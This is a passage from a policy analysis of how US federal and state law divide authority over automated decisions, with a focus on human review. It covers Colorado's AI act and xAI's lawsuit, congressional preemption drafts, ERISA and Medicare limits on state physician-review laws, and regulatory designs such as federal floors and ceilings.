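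The woman in Denver will therefore have a right to ask for human review in January, but no one can enforce it if her employer refuses. She cannot sue under the act, and the order binds the only official who could enforce it. Colorado could ask the court to lift the suspension on the grounds that the law xAI challenged no longer exists. That is a good argument, but Colorado also agreed to wording that expressly covered a replacement law.

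### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

xAI's suit also raises the Commerce Clause, which companies could use against almost any state AI law. From Congress's power over interstate commerce, courts infer that states may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how companies behave elsewhere.

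The producers also relied on a balancing test from 1970, under which even an evenhanded law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this too, by 5 to 4, but the five justices disagreed about why. Three thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, while two thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. Six of the nine justices would keep the test in some form, so a company can still use it.

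A right to human review should usually pass that test. It applies equally to employers in Denver and Dallas, and the Dallas employer can offer it to Colorado applicants without changing how it treats anyone else. The 2024 act was more open to challenge, because a developer that retrained a model to satisfy Colorado would probably have sold the same model everywhere. A company might still show that it faces a dozen inconsistent review procedures, but *Ross* suggests that this is mostly a complaint for Congress, which can impose one rule.

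### Free speech and existing federal statutes

The First Amendment protects speech from state control, so this argument works best against laws that regulate what an AI system produces. xAI has used it in two other states. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend a California law requiring companies to disclose information about their training data, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*.

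In July xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on software that generates fake nude images of people, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge denied a preliminary injunction in September because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed. Delay will be a weaker objection in Colorado, where the court set the timetable, but xAI will still have to show that the act would harm it.

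A duty to have a person review a file regulates conduct, so it is hard to challenge on free-speech grounds. Colorado also requires companies to speak, by giving notices and explanations, but courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. Lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. A company would have a better case if a state made it endorse a disputed opinion, such as that its own software was unfair.

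An existing federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), may be a more serious threat to part of Colorado's act. One of its clauses bars states from regulating certain subjects the FCRA already covers, including the duties of a company that refuses someone because of a credit or tenant-screening report. A landlord could argue that this clause displaces Colorado's duty to explain such a refusal. It is less clear that the clause would displace the right to human review, which has no counterpart in the FCRA. But applicants who never get the explanation will find it harder to use that right.

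### What the 2026 drafts in Congress would displace

Members of Congress have mostly moved away from a ban on all state AI laws. The newer House proposals cover the companies that build advanced models and leave states free to regulate how others use them.

| Proposal | Words that would displace state law | Would a state right to human review survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | Yes |
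| Senate draft, reported in September | No published text | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft, published in October | Under revision | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" | Yes |
| Trahan's outline, November | "floor preemption" | Yes |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the preemption would have expired after three years and would not have applied to laws on the use or deployment of AI. The rights that Colorado and California give people against deployers would therefore have survived, as would laws that allow only doctors to issue insurance denials.

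Colorado also requires developers to tell deployers about a system's limitations, a duty that would have been more vulnerable to preemption. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. If that disclosure counts as regulating development, a company could argue that Colorado's documentation duty does too. Losing that duty would weaken human review, because reviewers need to know where the software tends to go wrong. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms.

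The FRONTIER Act, from the same two sponsors, is more precise. It would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws and rules for deployers and users. The main uncertainty is who counts as a developer. An employer that adapts a language model to rank its own applicants might claim to be one. But a duty to have a person reconsider a rejected application applies to the employer as a deployer and falls outside the three areas.

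On November 19 Trahan published an outline that goes further. It would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones. This would change little for human review unless Congress added its own right to review. A court would then have to decide, for example, whether a state law with a faster but less thorough review is "more protective" than the federal one.

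The Senate draft's effect on human review is harder to judge because the scope of its override is unclear. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to require developers to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. State requirements for human review would survive if the override covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. If it covers "artificial intelligence" generally, the bill could remove protections for job applicants in exchange for rules about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

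In October, Politico published a confidential bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### After the November elections

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the change could bring a federal standard. A broad override of state laws would now need the support of Democratic leaders, and the leading House bill is moving toward protecting stronger state laws. President Trump could veto a bill that left those laws standing, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. A new statute that removes state rights to human review therefore looks unlikely in the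 next two years.

None of the preemption proposals had become law by early December, but the outgoing Congress still had a few weeks to pass one. The temporary spending law was due to expire on December 11, and supporters had repeatedly tried to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass.

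## Ways to divide the work between the states and the federal government

Congress has not overridden state AI laws in general, but older federal laws already limit whom the state laws can protect in health insurance. People in the same state can therefore have different rights when software helps refuse them the same care.

### Three patients on one street

Suppose three neighbors in Fresno are in rehabilitation hospitals after strokes, and each one's doctor asks for 14 more days. One neighbor works for a bakery that buys health insurance for its staff. Another works for a supermarket chain with a self-funded plan, meaning the chain pays for care itself and hires the bakery's insurer only to process claims. The third is retired and has a Medicare Advantage plan from the same insurer. The insurer's software recommends refusing all three requests.

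| | Bakery worker | Supermarket worker | Retiree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must look before a refusal | A physician or other competent professional | Nobody, expressly | A physician or other qualified professional |
| Where that rule comes from | California law | Federal benefits law, which leaves the point open | Federal Medicare rules |
| Where an appeal goes | The plan, then an outside reviewer | The plan, then an outside reviewer | Medicare's own appeals process |
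| Main regulator | California | US Department of Labor | CMS |

The supermarket worker's plan falls under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits. The insurer may have a doctor read her file anyway, as many insurers promised in 2025, but that promise was voluntary.

She has more protection once the plan has refused. The ERISA claims rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires the plan to give specific reasons and gives her 180 days to appeal. Whoever decides the appeal may not defer to the refusal, may not be the person who made it or that person's subordinate, and must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field. These requirements are stricter than Colorado's draft rules, which require an independent reviewer only where feasible. If she loses the appeal, she can go to a reviewer outside the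 plan. KFF explains that the Affordable Care Act extended this right to everyone with private coverage.

The federal rule can also require a faster answer than California's. If her approved stay has at least 24 hours left and a delay could jeopardize her recovery, the plan must answer within 24 hours, while California allows 72. The bakery worker gets this protection too, because ERISA covers employer plans whether or not they buy insurance. For her, the federal claims rule is a minimum that California's law adds to, but the supermarket worker gets only the federal rule.

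Neither worker can collect much if the plan was wrong. *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible to Fight* (2025), an article by the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward, explains that a patient who sues under ERISA can win the denied treatment and perhaps legal fees, but no damages for pain or lost wages. It describes the case of Frank Wurzbacher, whose insurer refused to cover the injections that controlled his prostate cancer but agreed to pay for castration. The insurer reversed its decision only after he had the surgery, when winning the injections in a lawsuit would no longer have helped him.

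### Why California cannot close the gap

Three clauses of ERISA create the difference between the two workers. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor § 1144*, the act supersedes state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. It exempts state laws that regulate insurance, so California can regulate the bakery's insurer. But it forbids states to treat a benefit plan itself as an insurer, so California's insurance law does not apply to the supermarket's plan, even though the same company handles the claim. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on these clauses to hold that a Pennsylvania law did not apply to a self-funded plan.

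No court had ruled on California's physician-review law when the law firm Miller & Chevalier discussed it in *The ERISA Edit*. The firm saw a strong argument that ERISA preempts the law, because a federal appeals court held in 1978 that ERISA preempted the older California statute it amends. Some of that reasoning might also threaten the bakery worker's protection. A challenge to that protection seems less likely to succeed, because in 2002 the Supreme Court let Illinois apply its outside-review law to insured plans. The American Medical Association's *Issue brief ERISA* cites that case.

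California probably couldn't avoid ERISA preemption by regulating the company that processes the claims. Tennessee tried something similar with pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for health plans, but a federal appeals court held that ERISA preempted the rules as applied to a self-funded plan and its manager. In *Sixth Circuit Holds Tennessee PBM Network and Steering Rules Are ERISA‑Preempted*, Flynn (2026) concludes that states may still regulate costs, such as what managers pay pharmacies, but not how a plan is structured and run. A rule about who reviews claims seems much closer to regulating how a plan is run.

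California law cannot protect the retiree either, but for a different reason. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage supersede every state law except those on licensing and solvency, under the eCFR's *Federal preemption of State law* (2005). She loses little for now, because Medicare itself requires a professional to review any refusal of coverage on medical grounds.

The gap is large. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 71 percent of workers with employer coverage, and 85 percent of those at larger firms, are in self-funded plans. Employer plans cover almost 157 million people under 65. If family members are divided between plan types as workers are, about 111 million of those people are in self-funded plans. Some of these are state and local government plans, which are exempt from ERISA. A stricter state law also gives employers another reason to self-fund.

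### Five designs and the statutes that use them

Congress could divide authority over automated decisions in several ways, and it has tried all of them on other subjects.

| Design | Who writes the rule | Who enforces it | If the federal rule is weak or unenforced | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Federal government sets a minimum, and states may add to it | Federal agencies, plus states for their own rules | States can fill the gap | Health privacy, equal credit |
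| Federal ceiling | Federal government alone | Whoever the statute names | Only Congress or the agency can fix it | Parts of credit reporting |
| Federal rules for building, state rules for use | Each for its own part | Each for its own part | States can act on use but not on design | Clean air rules for cars |
| Federal standards, state enforcement | Federal government | State attorneys general alongside a federal agency | States can sue, but only over the federal standard | Health privacy since 2009 |
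| Temporary federal rule | Federal government until a set date | Whoever the statute names | States regain their power when it expires | Credit reporting, 1996 to 2003 |

HIPAA, the health privacy law, sets minimum protections that states can help enforce. A state may protect medical records more strictly, and since 2009 state attorneys general have been able to sue over violations of the federal rule. Patients can't sue under HIPAA. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) also sets minimum protections, but it lets people sue. The federal regulator can exempt some lending in a state from ECOA's requirements if the state's own law is at least substantially similar and the state enforces it adequately.

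Credit reporting law divides authority by subject. States may generally add protections, except on subjects that Congress has reserved. This lets Congress impose uniformity only where it sees a need, but lawyers then fight over where each reserved subject ends.

The Clean Air Act is a good model for separating rules for how a product is built from rules for how people use it. The federal government sets emission standards for new cars, while states keep control over how cars are used, for example through inspections. California can ask for a waiver to set stricter standards, and other states can copy them, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of standards. But an exception that needs federal permission is vulnerable to changes in federal policy. Congress revoked three of California's waivers in 2025, and California sued.

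For air quality generally, the Clean Air Act has the federal government set limits on pollution and each state write a plan to meet them. If a state's plan is inadequate, the federal government must impose its own. A law requiring human review of automated decisions could work the same way, with a federal review procedure that applies only in states without an adequate one.

Congress may make a temporary limit on state regulation permanent. In 1996 it restricted state regulation of credit reporting until January 2004, then made the restrictions permanent a month before they were due to end. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban before making it permanent in 2016. An expiry date still gives supporters of state authority something to bargain with. The 2003 deal that made the credit reporting restrictions permanent also gave consumers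 free annual credit reports.

Congress could also exempt particular state laws from federal preemption, as it did under ERISA for Hawaii's 1974 law on employer health coverage. But it largely froze that law by refusing to exempt most later amendments. In *ERISA Preemption*, McCuskey and Fuse Brown (2018) drafted a more general system of waivers for state health reforms. California could use such a waiver to extend its physician-review law to the supermarket worker, though her protection would then depend on federal approval.

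### The case for one national rule

An employer with staff in 30 states would prefer uniform rules, so that it could write one notice, train its reviewers once and get one legal opinion. The consultancy Mercer notes that defenders of ERISA's preemption make this argument for companies with plans in several states. The argument is strong where state laws conflict or small differences between them are expensive to track.

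The savings are hard to measure. In a widely cited estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, put the cost of 50 different state privacy laws at more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure covers general privacy law and is of little use for estimating the cost of reviewing refused applications.

California's rules cover five of the seven fields of decisions that Zweifel-Keegan lists for Colorado. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the two sets of rules as "similar in operation", despite different definitions. A company could meet most of both states' requirements for individual decisions by giving California's fuller notice before a decision, sending Colorado's explanation after a refusal, and offering everyone an appeal to a reviewer who meets Colorado's definition. Complying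 with the second state's rules adds much less work than complying with the first's.

Looking at only two states may understate the burden of differing state laws, since ten more states could each choose a different deadline or definition. But the number of states mainly affects the cost of lawyers and paperwork, while reviewers' time depends on how many people ask for review. If 2,000 people ask and each review takes 20 minutes, the company needs about 667 hours whether they live in one state or thirty. A national rule also saves nothing for a landlord who owns apartments only in Denver, since that landlord has only one state's law to follow.

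Supporters of a national rule also argue, fairly, that a person's rights shouldn't depend on which state she lives in. A federal floor would achieve much of this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum. A ceiling would achieve it only if the federal rule is adequate, since otherwise people could be equal in having no rights at all. Federal control also doesn't guarantee equality, as the Fresno neighbors live in the same state but have different rights because of federal law.

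ERISA is the best evidence on this point. Congress made the rules uniform for employers that operate across the country, but it displaced state protections without replacing all of them. An attempt to expand patients' rights in the late 1990s failed amid fears of frivolous lawsuits and higher premiums, according to Roosevelt Forward. Anyone proposing a federal ceiling on state rules for automated decisions should have to write the federal protections first.

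### The case for state authority

States can try a rule before Congress agrees on it. Illinois had an outside-review law for health insurance years before the Affordable Care Act made outside review a national right. State experiments with regulating AI also go beyond the physician-review laws. RISE reports that an Illinois law starting in 2028 will require human review whenever an insurer pays a doctor for a cheaper service than the one billed. Like the physician-review laws, it does not cover self-funded ERISA plans.

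Legislators can learn little from differences between state laws unless somebody measures the results. To tell whether Arizona's wording protects patients better than Texas's, for example, somebody would have to compare how often careful reviewers would have reversed the refusals in each state. States could make their experiments much more useful by collecting the same figures. States also change their minds, which can waste money. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act did so for duties that never took effect.

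States are often closer to the decisions, too, because they license insurers, run unemployment systems and already employ people who handle complaints about both. They can also coordinate without Congress. KFF counted at least 25 states that had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body. Under the bulletin, insurers should document how they use AI and control the risks, and regulators can ask for test results. Model rules like this one give companies some uniformity while leaving each state free to do more.

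The strongest reason to keep state authority is that federal protection can shrink. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its ECOA rules, states could still enforce their own discrimination laws. States have less room to act on Medicare Advantage. In late 2025 six states criticized insurers' marketing and enrollment practices as unfair under state law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Courts and CMS So Far Agree States Are Preempted from Acting on MA Plan Marketing*. The following April CMS reversed marketing and enrollment safeguards that dated from 2023, as Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) explains, and states can do little to replace them. If CMS also dropped its rule on medical refusals, California's physician-review law would not automatically protect the retiree.

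State and local protection can fail as well. New York City enforced its hiring law poorly, and a court order currently stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the new act. A person is safer if both the federal and state governments can act, because one can still protect them if the other fails. A federal minimum standard that states can both exceed and enforce would allow this, though the two governments would duplicate some work.

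### Where development and use run together

The split between development and use in recent House proposals works for questions such as how to test a new model for catastrophic risks. It works less well for human review, because a reviewer at a bank or property company needs information that might be available only to the developer.

Colorado law requires developers to give deployers instructions for meaningful human review. California's rules impose no similar duty on developers, according to DLA Piper. If a federal law overrode Colorado's requirement, someone reviewing a hiring decision might not know, for example, that the software misreads résumés with career breaks.

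Other rights could be weakened too. Colorado employers have to name the data behind a refusal only as far as the developer has identified it. If developers had no duty to identify that data, applicants could learn less, even if the federal law left every duty on employers in place.

Updates make development even harder to separate from deployment. Suppose a vendor changes its ranking software in March to give more weight to gaps in employment. The change is development, but the employer uses the new version the next morning, and a reviewer trained in January may be relying on outdated instructions. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about such material updates within a reasonable time.

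Congress could avoid most of this by expressly preserving state rules that require developers to document software for deployers. If it didn't, a state could try to get the same result by regulating use, for example by forbidding employers to rank applicants with software unless they have its instructions, its known limitations and a record of recent changes. Vendors would then supply the documents or lose customers. But they might argue that this was still a rule on development. And if every vendor refused, a small landlord under a similar rule could do little.

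### Matching the designs to four tasks

A federal floor seems best for the definition of meaningful review. Congress could require that the reviewer examine the primary evidence, not defer to the original decision and have authority to change the result. ERISA's appeal rule already contains much of this wording. Companies could train reviewers on one set of national requirements, and a state could add its own, such as requiring reviewers to record a judgment before seeing the score. Congress should make each requirement a separate minimum to avoid disputes over which law is more protective overall.

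Federal agencies are the easiest case, because the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating them directly. Only Congress can turn the current White House memo on agencies' use of AI into rights that people can enforce and a later president can't withdraw. Congress can't order state officials to run a federal program, but it can attach conditions to federal money, as it already does with Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together. KFF notes that when a private plan runs a state's Medicaid coverage, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to refuse care, and states can add requirements through their contracts with the plans.

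For employers' hiring decisions and insured health coverage, states should remain the main regulators, with federal law setting minimum standards. Self-funded plans need a federal solution. The Labor Department could try to provide one by amending the claims rule to require that a qualified professional review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. ERISA guarantees a "full and fair" review, and KFF notes that the department has yet to explain what this means for AI. A court might find that the guarantee covers appeals, not first decisions, so a short amendment by Congress would be more secure.

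The department can already enforce the existing rule to some extent. KFF describes a case in which the department accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without considering whether each was medically necessary. The settlement created a fund for patients. But such investigations come after the refusals, and the department can't examine every plan.

The administrative cost of prior review should be modest. Suppose the supermarket's plan covers 20,000 people and the software recommends 1,000 medical refusals a year. If a doctor paid $200 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, review would cost $50,000 a year, or $2.50 per covered person. KFF puts the average yearly premium for one worker at $9,804. The plan would also have to pay for any care the doctor approved, but it has promised to cover necessary care, so that expense isn't a good reason to avoid review.

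The case for central rules is strongest for audits of systems sold nationwide. If an audit costs $150,000 and 20 states each require their own, the vendor pays $3 million for what may be the same test. A federal agency could set the method, approve the auditors and give every state the results. KFF mentions a proposal that the Food and Drug Administration review health insurers' algorithms before sale, as it does AI in medical devices. States could also agree to accept each other's audits without waiting for Congress.

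Even a good national audit can't replace a check on how each company uses the product. A hiring tool might recommend 60 percent of men and 58 percent of women at the vendor's suggested cut-off, which is a small gap. If an employer raises the cut-off, the figures might fall to 20 and 12 percent, and women's rate would be three-fifths of men's. So states should be able to test the employer's actual decisions. They should also be able to demand a new audit of the product if the federal agency hasn't completed one by a set deadline.
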